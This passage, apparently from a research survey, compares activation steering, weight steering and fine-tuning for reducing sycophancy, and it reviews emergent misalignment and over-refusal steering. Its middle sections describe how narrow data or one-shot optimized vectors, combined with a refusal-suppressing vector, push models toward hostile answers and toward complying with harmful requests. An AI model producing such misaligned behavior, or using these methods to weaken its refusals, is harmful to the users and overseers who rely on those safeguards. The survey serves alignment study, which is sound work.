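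In a post announcing the work, Turner (2024), in *Steering Llama 2 with contrastive activation additions*, one of the researchers, wrote that steering outperformed fine-tuning. One reader objected that fine-tuning had basically removed the sycophancy and that steering had added nothing measurable. Turner replied that the prediction had only been that the two benefits would add up. Each method had brought sycophancy down to about zero, which left no room for an extra benefit, so checking the prediction would require a harder test. The published results, with a different judge, are as follows:

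| Fine-tuning | Steering | Probability of the sycophantic choice | Free-text sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| None | Toward sycophancy | 0.62 | 1.26 |
| None | Away from it | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| Toward sycophancy | None | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| Away from it | None | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| Away from it | Away from it | 0.33 | 0.42 |

Fine-tuning toward sycophancy removed all sycophancy from the model's free-text answers. The fine-tuned model also picked the sycophantic answer on only 44% of the new multiple-choice questions, which is worse than guessing, so it had not learned the behavior. Its free-text score is therefore weak evidence of a failure to generalize from multiple choice to free text, which is how Panickssery and colleagues interpret it.

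Fine-tuning away from sycophancy is the better test because the resulting model reached 90% accuracy on new multiple-choice questions. In that format, fine-tuning reduced sycophancy more than steering did (to 0.29, compared with 0.54). But it did not change the free-text score, while steering lowered that score from 0.58 to 0.26 out of 10. This favors steering, but the evidence is weak because the untreated model was hardly sycophantic in free text. Steering's reduction amounts to a total of 16 points across 50 answers.

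Sycophancy was also unusual among the seven behaviors in the study, because for five of the other six, fine-tuning toward the behavior raised the free-text score more than steering did. For example, the score for corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction, rose from 2.82 to 6.49 with fine-tuning and to 4.70 with steering. Panickssery and colleagues did not tune the fine-tuning settings and note that better ones would leave less for steering to add. With the settings they used, adding steering to fine-tuning moved the score further in both directions for three of the seven behaviors.

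Turner suggests why the effects of steering and fine-tuning might add together. Once training has made a model almost certain to choose answer A, the loss is close to zero, so more training on the same examples changes little. But the activations after answer A still differ from those after answer B, and steering with that difference can change the model's behavior further. One reader proposed DPO on the answer pairs as a fairer comparison with steering, since it also learns from the contrast between two answers.

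### Effects that vary and reverse

A steering vector can work on some questions and backfire on others, which its average effect may not show. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested CAA on individual questions from 40 datasets, using Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. At seven steering strengths, they measured the gap between the model's score for the answer that shows the behavior and its score for the other answer. They then fitted a straight line to these gaps, and its slope is the steerability. If strengths of −1, 0 and 1 give gaps of −1, 0.5 and 2, the steerability is 1.5. A negative slope means that steering toward a behavior makes it less likely.

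Every dataset had some questions with negative slopes, and in several datasets almost half the questions did. The answer format was part of the cause. Tan and colleagues had balanced the examples so that the desired answer was A as often as B, but many vectors still worked better when the desired answer was one particular letter, so those vectors had picked up something other than the intended behavior. Each dataset was about equally steerable in the two models, which suggests that the examples matter more than the model.

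Tan and colleagues also added prompt instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behavior. Vectors that worked well without these instructions usually worked well with them. The rank correlation across datasets was 0.891 for Llama and 0.694 for Qwen, where 1 would mean the order stayed the same. But steering had a weaker effect on average with the instructions, and it tended to transfer less well where they had changed the model's unsteered behavior more. The study did not compare steering with fine-tuning, so it does not show whether fine-tuning's effects would have varied less from question to question.

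Steering worked less well when the test questions differed more from those used to make the vectors. In *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025) made vectors for traits such as honesty and power-seeking from multiple-choice questions, then tested them on 540 new questions written to resemble real use. The vectors had no obvious effect on either Llama 3 8B or Llama 3 70B.

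Later work with more careful tuning is more encouraging. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) returned to the seven behaviors from the original CAA study, chose the layer and strength separately for each one in four models, then froze these settings before the final test. Effects on the tuning questions closely predicted effects on new questions of the same kind (rank correlation 0.945), but transfer to free text was uneven.

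### Subtracting one fine-tune from another

Fierro and Roger (2025), in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, compare activation steering with a method that changes the weights, using the same examples for both. They call it contrastive weight steering. For sycophancy it works like this:

1. Ask the model simple questions under a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) that calls for sycophancy, and save the answers. Do the same with a system prompt that calls for the opposite.
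2. Remove the system prompts. Fine-tune one copy of the model on the sycophantic answers and another on the opposite answers, both with LoRA.
3. Subtract the original weights θ from each copy to get two task vectors, τ₊ and τ₋.
4. Take the difference, w = τ₊ − τ₋.
5. Add a multiple of w to the model's weights to make it more sycophantic, or subtract one to make it less so.

The subtraction in step 4 removes the weight changes that the two fine-tunes have in common. Suppose a model has two weights, and the sycophantic fine-tune changes them by (0.5, 0.3) while the opposite one changes them by (−0.4, 0.3). The shared change of 0.3 to the second weight might reflect the length or format of the answers, which are the same in both training sets. Subtracting gives (0.9, 0), which keeps only the change that separates the two behaviors, whereas a single task vector would also include the shared change.

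The method depends on weight changes adding up roughly linearly. Fierro and Roger think this is plausible because fine-tuning changes the weights so little. The resulting weight change can also be added to other models fine-tuned from the same original model.

Fierro and Roger's baselines included activation steering with persona vectors, which are differences between average activations on answers that show a trait and on answers that show its opposite, and plain fine-tuning on the answers with the trait. They deliberately kept all the examples narrow because they expect that people may one day be able to judge an AI system's behavior only in situations much simpler than those in which it works. A useful method therefore has to carry over from simple examples to harder cases.

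### Four tests of weight steering

The first experiment measured sycophancy on test sets further from the original examples than those in earlier studies of activation steering. Fierro and Roger found activation steering surprisingly weak on these test sets. Weight steering did better, especially at changing the content of answers and not just their tone. A model that changed only its tone might stop praising the all-dessert diet as a great idea but still recommend it. Weight steering also achieved more control before general ability began to suffer, so its advantage was not simply due to stronger steering.

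In the second experiment, sycophancy came from the training data. Fierro and Roger fine-tuned a model to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. In every training example, the user suggested the correct answer, so the model could succeed either by doing the arithmetic or by copying the user. In the test, the user was always wrong, so only doing the arithmetic worked. After this training, steering the weights against sycophancy helped more than steering the activations. Fierro and Roger describe the repair as partial, but the model kept its gains on the task itself.

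The third experiment steered models toward "evilness" and had them choose between ethical and unethical actions in multiple-choice questions. When the models answered directly, activation steering generalized less well than weight steering. When they reasoned in writing first, the results were surprisingly sensitive to the exact format. Activation steering produced final answers that did not match the preceding reasoning more often than weight steering did, possibly because a steering vector affects every token, including the one that states the final choice, and could change that choice regardless of the reasoning.

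In the last experiment, Fierro and Roger trained a model on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, so that it never refused. They then tried to restore its refusals using only a narrow set of blatantly harmful questions. They tested the result on GSMDanger, a set of harmful questions worded like school arithmetic, where the habit of always answering conflicts with the need to refuse. Weight steering restored refusals, but activation steering based on the same refusal data did not. Steering away from evilness also helped less when applied to activations than to weights.

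Fierro and Roger report that a much simpler baseline, mixed training, also generalized surprisingly far. It adds refusal examples to the arithmetic examples in the fine-tuning data. A developer who still controls the training run may therefore have little need for weight arithmetic. Weight arithmetic is more useful when the model has already been fine-tuned, or when someone wants to adjust the strength afterward without training again.

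The tasks were simple and controlled, and the checks for side effects were narrow multiple-choice tests. The main comparison included only one kind of activation steering, persona vectors. Fierro and Roger did not steer during fine-tuning, which had sometimes worked better than steering afterward in earlier studies. They also did little to optimize weight steering, so its results could probably improve. In addition, a direction built from recognizable bad behavior may fail to change subtler kinds.

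The choice of steering method may matter a great deal. A reader of the post tried weight steering on a small model to make its moral judgments less deferential to authority. Weight steering scored 19.03 on the main measure, ahead of a carefully written prompt (17.36) and five other steering methods, but behind eight methods that act on activations. The test was informal and covered a different behavior, but it suggests that weight steering does not outperform activation steering in general, even if it outperforms persona vectors.

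### Which behaviors steering can change

Part of the variation in results comes from the behavior itself. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, made vectors for 50 behaviors in Llama 3.1 8B and compared them with a prompt asking for the same behavior. A judge model scored how strongly the answers showed it, from 0 to 100:

| Kind of behavior | Steering | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
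| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behavior, such as sycophancy and deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Sycophancy was among the behaviors that steering increased most. Bas and Novak conclude that steering can strengthen a disposition the model already has, but does poorly at adding knowledge, such as the details of Marie Curie's life. This is consistent with Fierro and Roger's findings on tone and content. A model can flatter by changing only its manner, but it also needs the right fact to correct a false belief. However, these scores measure how well steering produces a trait, and steering also made responses much less coherent and relevant. A vector that makes a model sycophantic may not reduce sycophancy in a model that is already sycophantic.

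Chen and colleagues tested both directions on three models and three datasets. If a method gives smooth control, honesty should rise steadily with steering strength, and the rank correlation between the two should be close to 1. For CAA, the average correlation was −0.12. On one dataset, raising the strength from 80 to 120 cut Gemma 2 9B's rate of honest answers from 38.3% to 13.4%, and at 180 the rate was still only 23.2%.

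Their own method also needs no gradient training. It finds the 100 or 150 directions along which the differences between sycophantic and honest activations vary most, then splits each activation into a part z that lies within those directions and a remainder r. The new activation is

h′ = μ + β²z + βr

where μ is an average that the method subtracts before making the split. Setting β above 1 magnifies z more than r and makes the model more honest, and setting it below 1 does the reverse. The average correlation was 0.92. Yet the largest reduction in sycophancy that the method achieved averaged 15.4%, not far above the 13.2% for CAA. The main improvement was in predictability.

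A single vector may be hard to control partly because sycophancy has several parts. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) separates sycophantic agreement, sycophantic praise and genuine agreement by their directions in the activations. A vector that mixes these can do damage. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), a vector against sycophancy also made a model agree less with true statements. The model represented the two kinds of agreement differently, but the vector overlapped equally with both. In the terms used earlier, it lacked control specificity.

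Steering with other directions may be safer. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reuses vectors for roles such as a skeptic or a judge, which were not built to target sycophancy. They achieved 68–98% of the sycophancy reduction from a purpose-built CAA vector and preserved accuracy when the user was right, according to the summary in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026). The latter study looked for a direction behind a related behavior, giving in when a user pushes back, and found no usable one in either of its two models.

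### Shrinking part of one matrix

A direct edit to the weights can reduce sycophancy without any examples of it. Noël (2026), in *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon*, starts from the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The u's and v's are vectors of length 1, and the numbers σ, called singular values, give the size of each term, from largest to smallest. The first term is the matrix's dominant direction. Noël's edit shrinks this term in a single MLP matrix and leaves the others unchanged. For example, if the singular values are 10, 3 and 1, halving the first gives 5, 3 and 1. An edit that shrinks only one direction is called a rank-one edit.

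Noël finds the right layer by measuring how far the dominant part of each matrix stands out from the rest. The measurement requires only the weights and gives an upper limit on how strong the edit can safely be. Stronger edits damaged other abilities, though in one small model, Gemma-4-E2B-it, the edit both reduced sycophancy and improved reasoning.

Noël reports in *Belief Without Justification* that shrinking the dominant part of the matrix lowered the rate of sycophantic choices by 31 to 77 percentage points in ten of eleven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Enlarging it raised sycophancy by 18 points on neutral prompts, which is good evidence that this part helps cause the behavior. The edit failed on Mistral-7B-v0.3, as Noël had predicted from the model's weights, where deference to the user was spread across many directions instead of concentrated in one.

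These reductions are large, but they were measured with forced-choice questions. When Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model to be less sycophantic, it also improved greatly on such questions, but its free-text answers stayed the same. Forced-choice questions also measure agreement better than praise, so an edit could score well on them and leave much of the flattery in place.

### What the comparison isolates

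Weight steering uses gradient descent, yet it generalized further than activation steering, so avoiding gradient training isn't enough to make an intervention generalize well. Both methods used the same examples, so the data can't explain the gap. The comparison with plain fine-tuning is less even, because plain fine-tuning used only answers that showed the trait, while weight steering also trained on answers that showed the opposite.

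As described in the first section, a weight change can affect each input differently, and gradient descent optimizes it for its effect on the model's answers. These two differences could explain why weight steering did better.

In *First-Order Steering*, Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026) offer a way to separate the two. They start with a LoRA fine-tune and calculate how a small fraction of its weight change would shift the activations for each of many inputs. They then average these shifts to get a steering vector. In the toy model from the first section, the learned update added 2, 1.28 and 0 to the first number of three activations. The average is about 1.09, so the steering vector is (1.09, 0). It keeps the direction that training found but adds the same amount whatever the input.

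Kunda and colleagues report that such vectors control behavior more accurately than existing activation steering methods, both for single behaviors and for combinations. The advantage probably comes from how training chose the direction, since these vectors are also constant and can't adapt to each input. If so, activation steering did poorly in Fierro and Roger's experiments partly because averaging activations gave a poor steering direction.

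The form of the change also seems to matter. Adila and colleagues got better results by training a weight update and an activation change together than by training either alone. If the two were interchangeable, combining them should have added nothing.

The methods also differ in which parts of the model they change, and this varies even among fine-tuning methods. In *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* (2024), fine-tuning all the weights reduced sycophancy but harmed general abilities, so the researchers trained only the components most involved in sycophancy. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) describes fine-tuning about 3% of the MLP neurons in two Gemma 2 models, which matched or beat the best earlier results on four sycophancy tests. Like Noël's edit, this changes only a small part of the MLPs, but it relies on gradient descent and examples. Running both on the same models and testing them on free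 text would show much more directly what the training contributes.

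## Broad misbehavior from narrow data, by fine-tuning and by steering

Researchers want a correction for sycophancy to generalize beyond its examples, but the same kind of generalization is harmful when the examples are bad. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples also misbehaves in unrelated areas. Steering vectors from equally narrow data can have this effect too. However, the vectors in all the main experiments so far are borderline cases of training-free steering, because producing them involved gradient descent.

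### Insecure code and unrelated questions

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which a user asks for a program and the answer contains an undisclosed security flaw. The fine-tuned model then gave some harmful or hostile answers to open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A model fine-tuned on secure code did not give such answers. In this line of work, a judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer usually counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold excludes gibberish.

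The best-known rate of emergent misalignment, 20%, comes from eight questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that Betley and colleagues picked these questions afterward because the answers were interesting, and that the rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the eight-question experiment with GPT-4o, 7.5% of the answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, compared with 0.2% after secure code. The model trained on insecure code still refused 98.1% of openly harmful requests, compared with 99.0% after secure code. Emergent misalignment differs from a loss of refusals because it appears in responses to harmless requests.

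The effect also occurs in newer large models. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, used the same code datasets and the same eight questions. These are the average alignment scores, where higher is better:

| Model | Original | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
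| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Fine-tuning on secure code also lowered the two Qwen models' scores, so part of their drop came from fine-tuning on code of any kind.

Smaller models are less likely to become misaligned when fine-tuned on insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein tested 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters and trained nearly all of them on insecure code twice. Only two models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned both times. Training on reckless medical advice produced misaligned answers in all 12 models, which is less surprising because many of the test questions also concerned safety and harm.

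How far the misbehavior spreads depends more on the task than on the topic. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) built 12 sets of bad examples by crossing three topics (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, criticizing and summarizing). They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on one set at a time and tested each resulting model on all 12. A model trained on bad medical tutoring, for instance, tended to misbehave more when tutoring about finance than when summarizing medical texts.

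Askin and colleagues also brought misalignment close to zero by fine-tuning on good examples from almost any topic and task. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives a reason for caution about such repairs. In its experiments, a few good examples at first seemed to erase the misalignment almost immediately, but this was largely due to differences in response length. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly misalign and realign the models.

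### A vector from a single example

Dunefsky and Cohan (2025), in *One-Shot Optimized Steering Vectors Mediate Safety-Relevant Behaviors in LLMs*, found that vectors that steer a model toward vulnerable code can also lead to harmful answers to unrelated questions. Dunefsky describes such an experiment in a forum post, *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too*. The model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, received an ordinary request for a web server along with the first lines of a harmless answer. Dunefsky left the weights alone and used gradient descent on a steering vector v, so that a malicious continuation y became more probable:

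loss = (log p_v(y | ordinary request) − c·log p(y | malicious request))²

Here p_v is the probability with steering. The second term is the probability that the unsteered model gives to y when the user explicitly asks for malicious code, multiplied by a fixed fraction c. The loss is zero once the steered probability reaches this target. Dunefsky found that aiming for a target instead of maximizing the probability produced vectors for more general harmful behavior and avoided focusing too much on one piece of code.

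Dunefsky made four such vectors, each for a different kind of malicious code. These often caused refusals when used alone, so Dunefsky trained another vector to discourage refusals and applied it together with each of them. On the eight questions from the original study, steered answers were far more likely to be harmful than unsteered ones. The vector that discouraged refusals had much less effect by itself. The post reports distributions of scores instead of a single rate. On the question about ruling the world, the word "suppress" appeared in 3 to 19 of the first 100 steered answers, depending on the vector, and in none of the unsteered ones.

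A single example was enough here, although Betley and colleagues had found that fine-tuning needs a diverse dataset to produce emergent misalignment. A commenter who had worked on that study suggested that a fine-tuned model can simply memorize a few examples, whereas a single vector has too little capacity to do so. Dunefsky largely agreed. The toy model in the first section illustrates this idea, since a learned update can leave some activations unchanged but adding a constant vector shifts all of them.

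The single example was also more blatantly malicious than those in the original study. Dunefsky saw no sign of the effect with less obviously malicious code, and suspected that the model was too weak to recognize it as malicious. Narrow data may cause broad misbehavior only if the model already represents the data as bad.

The four vectors pointed in partly similar directions. Their cosine similarities, which are 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, ranged from 0.22 to 0.37. These values are well above chance in a space of 5,120 dimensions, but too low for the vectors to be copies of a single "misalignment direction."

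The type of answer also changed as the steering became stronger. With one of the vectors, weak steering left most answers harmless, and somewhat stronger steering made generally misaligned answers more common. At high strength, the answers turned to hacking and computer code, the narrow behavior the vector was trained to produce. Dunefsky speculates that weak steering adds only what makes sense in the context of the question, while strong steering overrides that context.

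### Vectors from fine-tuned models

Cao and colleagues made their vectors from six models fine-tuned on the insecure-code dataset, using the average shift in activations that fine-tuning caused. They computed this shift from the programming requests without the answers. They then multiplied it by 3 and added it to the original model's activations at two to four neighboring layers, while the model processed the prompt and the first three tokens of its answer.

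Their two benchmarks, StrongREJECT (313 prompts) and HEx-PHI (300 prompts), consist of harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of answers that were both harmful and coherent:

| Model | StrongREJECT: original | Fine-tuned | Steered | HEx-PHI: original | Fine-tuned | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.0 | 11.5 | 18.2 | 0.3 | 21.7 | 27.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.3 | 13.4 | 19.8 | 0.0 | 26.3 | 39.7 |
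| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0 | 19.8 | 23.3 | 0.0 | 28.7 | 35.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 1.6 | 21.7 | 57.5 | 4.3 | 32.7 | 62.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.9 | 1.9 | 11.2 | 2.7 | 6.7 | 15.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2 | 0.6 | 20.5 | 4.3 | 8.0 | 34.0 |

Steering produced harmful answers more often than fine-tuning in all 12 comparisons. Steering vectors from models fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips also raised the rates of harmful answers in Qwen3.5-27B.

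Cao and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is generally more severe with steering than with fine-tuning. However, their benchmarks measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, while Betley and colleagues discovered misbehavior that nobody asked for. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o rarely complied with harmful requests. Cao's results show that a vector from narrow data can weaken refusals across many kinds of request, but they are only indirect evidence about unrequested misbehavior. Dunefsky's experiment is closer to what Betley and colleagues found.

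The steered answers contained less stray code. A judge scored the unneeded programming content in each harmful answer from 0 to 100. For Qwen3.5-27B on StrongREJECT, the average was 40 after fine-tuning and 11 with steering. Steering had the lower average for every model on both benchmarks, though some of the fine-tuned averages are based on very few answers, and Llama's on only two. One likely reason is that the vectors came from the requests alone, so they could not include changes that occur only while a model writes code. Steering also stopped after the first three tokens, while fine-tuned weights affect the whole answer.

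### Steering harder than the fine-tune

Cao and colleagues amplified the steering but gave the fine-tuned models only their ordinary update, so the comparison was not at equal strength. At a single layer, a steering strength of 1 would reproduce the average shift that fine-tuning caused there. They used a strength of 3 at several consecutive layers, and the residual stream carries each addition forward. Four similar vectors at a strength of 3 add up to a shift about 12 times as large as the original, although it lasts for only part of the text.

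Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 7 of the 313 StrongREJECT prompts before fine-tuning and 2 after. Steering the original model with the enlarged shift raised the count to 64. A fairer test would first enlarge the fine-tuning update until the fine-tuned and steered models wrote insecure code equally often.

In a separate test on Qwen3.5-27B, Cao and colleagues varied the strength while steering the first 16 layers:

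| Strength | Harmful and coherent answers (%) | Coherent answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 100 |
| 2.5 | 37.4 | not given |
| 3 | 12.8 | 20.1 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 1.3 |

The rate of harmful answers falls at high strength because the model stops producing meaningful text. At a strength of 5, the average coherence score was 4.3 out of 100. A low rate is therefore a good sign only if the answers are still coherent.

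The choice of layers mattered just as much. At a strength of 3, steering layers 22–25 gave a rate of 33.6%, while moving the window down by one layer gave 14.4%. The main result for this model also comes from layers 22–25, so it reflects the best of the four windows tried on the same prompts. However, the main result is 23.3%, even though its stated settings are the same as those that gave 33.6%. This unexplained gap of about 10 points is larger than the 3.5-point difference between steering and fine-tuning for this model. The much larger differences for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and Llama are harder to dismiss, but unequal strength could explain them.

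### Predicting how far a behavior spreads

One way to account for unequal strength is to track how often a behavior appears, both on the training topic and elsewhere, as the training gets stronger. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues did this in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) with Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, Llama 3 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Falcon Mamba 7B, which is not a transformer.

They fine-tuned each model on unsafe advice about either medicine or extreme sports. They then used a judge model to measure how often the models' answers were unsafe, both on the training topic (the in-domain rate) and on other topics such as cooking, home repairs and cybersecurity (the out-of-domain rates). They repeated this with many training settings, including learning rates from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻². A second set of experiments used sycophantic answers about law and medicine.

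Such rates tend to follow a curve when plotted directly, because they cannot go below 0% or above 100%. The probit transform stretches the ends of the scale by replacing a rate p with the number z that has a share p of a standard normal distribution below it. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 90% becomes 1.28. On this scale, the step from 90% to 98% is as large as the step from 50% to 78%.

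After the transform, the two rates roughly followed a straight line:

z_out = α + β·z_in

The slope β is how quickly the out-of-domain rate rises with the in-domain rate, and α shifts the whole line up or down. For a given pair of topics, the models mostly shared one line, so Mukherjee and colleagues could fit it on four models and use it to predict the fifth. The median R² of these predictions, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, was 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for sycophancy. One exception was OLMo when trained on sports and tested on medicine. Its slope was 0.16, while the other models had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66.

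Common ways of restraining fine-tuning barely changed the line. For Qwen2.5-14B trained on medical advice, LoRA with ranks from 1 to 256 gave slopes within 0.13 of those from training all the weights. Weight decay, which pulls weights toward zero during training, also changed the slopes by at most 0.13. Gentler settings made the model safer on other topics mainly because it learned less of the unsafe behavior on the training topic.

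This seems to conflict with Schreiber and Goldstein's results from stopping training early. With insecure code, they could usually avoid detectable misalignment and still keep, on average, 93% of what the model had learned about writing it. (Steering or ablation during fine-tuning can also prevent the effect.) But writing insecure code and giving hostile answers are quite different behaviors, so a model can learn one long before the other. Mukherjee and colleagues measured one behavior, unsafe advice, across different topics. When Schreiber and Goldstein used medical advice, their result was much closer to that of Mukherjee and colleagues. Misalignment appeared early, and no stopping point avoided it while keeping 90% of the learning.

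The line also covers only spread between topics that all involve giving advice, and Askin and colleagues found that misbehavior spreads more easily across topics than across tasks. The judge also used broader criteria than the one in the original study. It labeled 25.4% of 547,156 answers unsafe, while 4.3% were labeled misaligned under the original criteria. The rates still followed lines under the original criteria, though much of the misbehavior they measure is dangerous advice rather than open hostility.

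### Training early or late layers

Restricting training to particular layers did change the slope. Mukherjee and colleagues trained three consecutive layers at a time and left the rest of the model unchanged. For unsafe advice, training the last three layers gave a lower slope than training the first three in 48 of 50 combinations of model and topic pair. For the pair from medical advice to home repairs, the slope was 0.63 when the first three layers were trained and 0.37 when the last three were.

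Suppose that training brings the in-domain rate to 90%, so z_in is 1.28, and that α is −0.5 in both cases (an illustrative value). Then

- first three layers: z_out = −0.5 + 0.63 × 1.28 = 0.31, a rate of about 62%
- last three layers: z_out = −0.5 + 0.37 × 1.28 = −0.03, a rate of about 49%

The model gives unsafe medical advice equally often in both cases, but late-layer training causes less unsafe advice about home repairs. This advantage depends on how well the model has learned the behavior. At an in-domain rate of 50%, z_in is 0 and both lines give 31%. At 10%, late-layer training causes more unsafe home-repair advice than early-layer training, about 16% compared with 10%. A lower slope therefore doesn't mean less spread at every level of training, and real lines can also differ in α. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore claim less transfer only once the model has learned the behavior well.

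Training early layers can make a behavior spread more than training the whole model. In OLMo, the slope from medicine to sports was 1.15 for the first three layers, 0.82 for the whole model and 0.69 for the last three. The researchers found a similar pattern when they trained Qwen2.5-14B to answer questions about Wikipedia passages and tested it on other kinds of text, scoring it with reference answers instead of a judge. Sycophancy, however, spread about equally well from early and late layers, and its out-of-domain rates were close to the in-domain ones.

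These experiments all used gradient descent and supervised fine-tuning, yet the slopes differed greatly. For unsafe advice, generalization depended more on where in the model the change was made than on its rank or the amount of weight decay. If that held for steering as well, a developer could limit how broadly a vector's effects spread by adding it late in the model.

Mukherjee and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-14B by steering one layer at a time at strengths from 1 to 8 and fitting a line at each layer to the rate of unsafe answers against strength. The slopes showed no consistent trend with depth. Steering the middle layers produced the most unsafe answers, while steering early or late layers often produced few. The slopes were noisy where the rate barely changed with strength, so the lack of a trend is only weak evidence that depth doesn't matter for steering. Still, the result shows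 that the pattern from fine-tuning can't be assumed to hold for steering, even in the same model and for the same behavior.

### Whether the vector inherits its breadth

The vectors in this last test came from a model that Mukherjee and colleagues had fine-tuned on unsafe medical advice. They ran that model on unsafe and safe answers to the same medical questions and used the average difference in its activations to steer the original model. Cao and colleagues also needed a fine-tuned model to make their vectors. In both cases, the model may have generalized during fine-tuning, before the vectors were computed. If so, comparing the vectors with the fine-tuned model means comparing fine-tuning with an amplified part of its own effect.

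Steering vectors do not fully reproduce the effects of fine-tuning. In *emergent misalignment on a budget*, LoRA fine-tuning of a single layer of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B was enough to cause emergent misalignment, but steering vectors derived from that update reproduced only part of the effect. Cao and colleagues found a similar gap in a control experiment. After fine-tuning on secure code, Qwen3.5-27B gave harmful and coherent answers to 9.9% of the StrongREJECT prompts and 15% of the HEx-PHI prompts. Steering with a vector from this model, at the usual strength of 3, produced harmful and coherent answers to 0% of the prompts in both sets, even though nearly all the answers were coherent. The average shift captured by the vector did not include whatever had weakened the refusals during secure-code training.

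This control also makes it less likely that any large change to the model's activations would have weakened the refusals. Earlier work cited by Cao and colleagues found that even random vectors can weaken refusals. But Cao and colleagues did not scale the secure-code vector to the same length as the insecure-code one, so it may have changed the activations less.

Dunefsky's result cannot be inherited from a fine-tuned model, because the model's weights never changed. But gradient descent still chose the direction, by raising the probability of a particular answer. A training-free test would run the original model on insecure and secure answers to the same programming requests, then steer it with the average difference in its activations, at a strength that made it write insecure code as often as the fine-tuned model. If this steering also led to harmful answers about unrelated subjects, neither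 a fine-tuned model nor gradient descent would be necessary for misbehavior to spread.

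## What steering changes besides its target

The side effects in emergent misalignment come from bad examples, but steering can also do damage when both the examples and the goal are good. One such goal is to reduce over-refusal, as when a model won't explain how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. Goyal and Daumé steered four models toward answering harmless requests like this one, then measured the three kinds of specificity from the first section: general (fluency and accuracy on MMLU and GSM8K), control (refusals of plainly harmful requests) and robust (refusals of the same harmful requests in disguise).

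### Less over-refusal, weaker defenses

Goyal and Daumé compared five kinds of steering. One used a difference of means. Three others needed gradient descent: a probe, ReFT-r1 and a vector trained to make the example answers more probable. The fifth, partial orthogonalization, starts with one direction for over-refusal and another for justified refusal. It removes from the first whatever it shares with the second, then ablates what is left. In the main experiment, the examples for the other four methods included refusals of harmful requests, so all five methods were designed to protect justified refusals.

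These are the results for the difference of means, in percent, before and after steering. The second set of harmless requests came from a different source than the examples. A safety classifier judged the answers to harmful requests.

| Model | Harmless requests answered | Harmless requests answered, second set | Safe answers to plainly harmful requests | Safe answers to disguised harmful requests |
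|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84 → 92 | 43 → 58 | 97 → 93 | 55 → 27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84 → 94 | 52 → 86 | 88 → 86 | 60 → 44 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68 → 100 | 64 → 95 | 95 → 87 | 92 → 77 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63 → 81 | 35 → 54 | 92 → 96 | 60 → 44 |

Over-refusal fell on both sets, and the models still handled most plainly harmful requests safely. But the share of unsafe answers to disguised requests rose from 45% to 73% in Llama-3.1-8B, and it rose by varying amounts in all 20 combinations of model and method. On average, the share of safe answers fell by about 16 points for disguised requests and only about 1 point for plain ones, so a developer who tested only plain requests would have missed nearly all of the decline.

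Partial orthogonalization helped somewhat. Its average loss on disguised requests was 14 points, compared with 19 for the difference of means.

Steering mostly preserved general abilities. The vector trained on the example answers in Qwen2.5-7B was the only combination of method and model that caused a statistically significant drop. It cut MMLU accuracy from 62% to 33% and GSM8K accuracy from 19% to 2%, and it made the model's writing much less fluent. Each test had only 500 questions, however, so it could have missed smaller losses. For instance, the difference of means lowered Llama-3.1-8B's MMLU accuracy from 55% to 48%, which was not statistically significant.

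### Why plain requests hide the damage

Goyal and Daumé found that, in Qwen2.5-7B, activations for disguised harmful requests lay close to those for harmless ones. A vector that makes the model more likely to answer harmless requests may therefore also make it more likely to answer disguised harmful ones.

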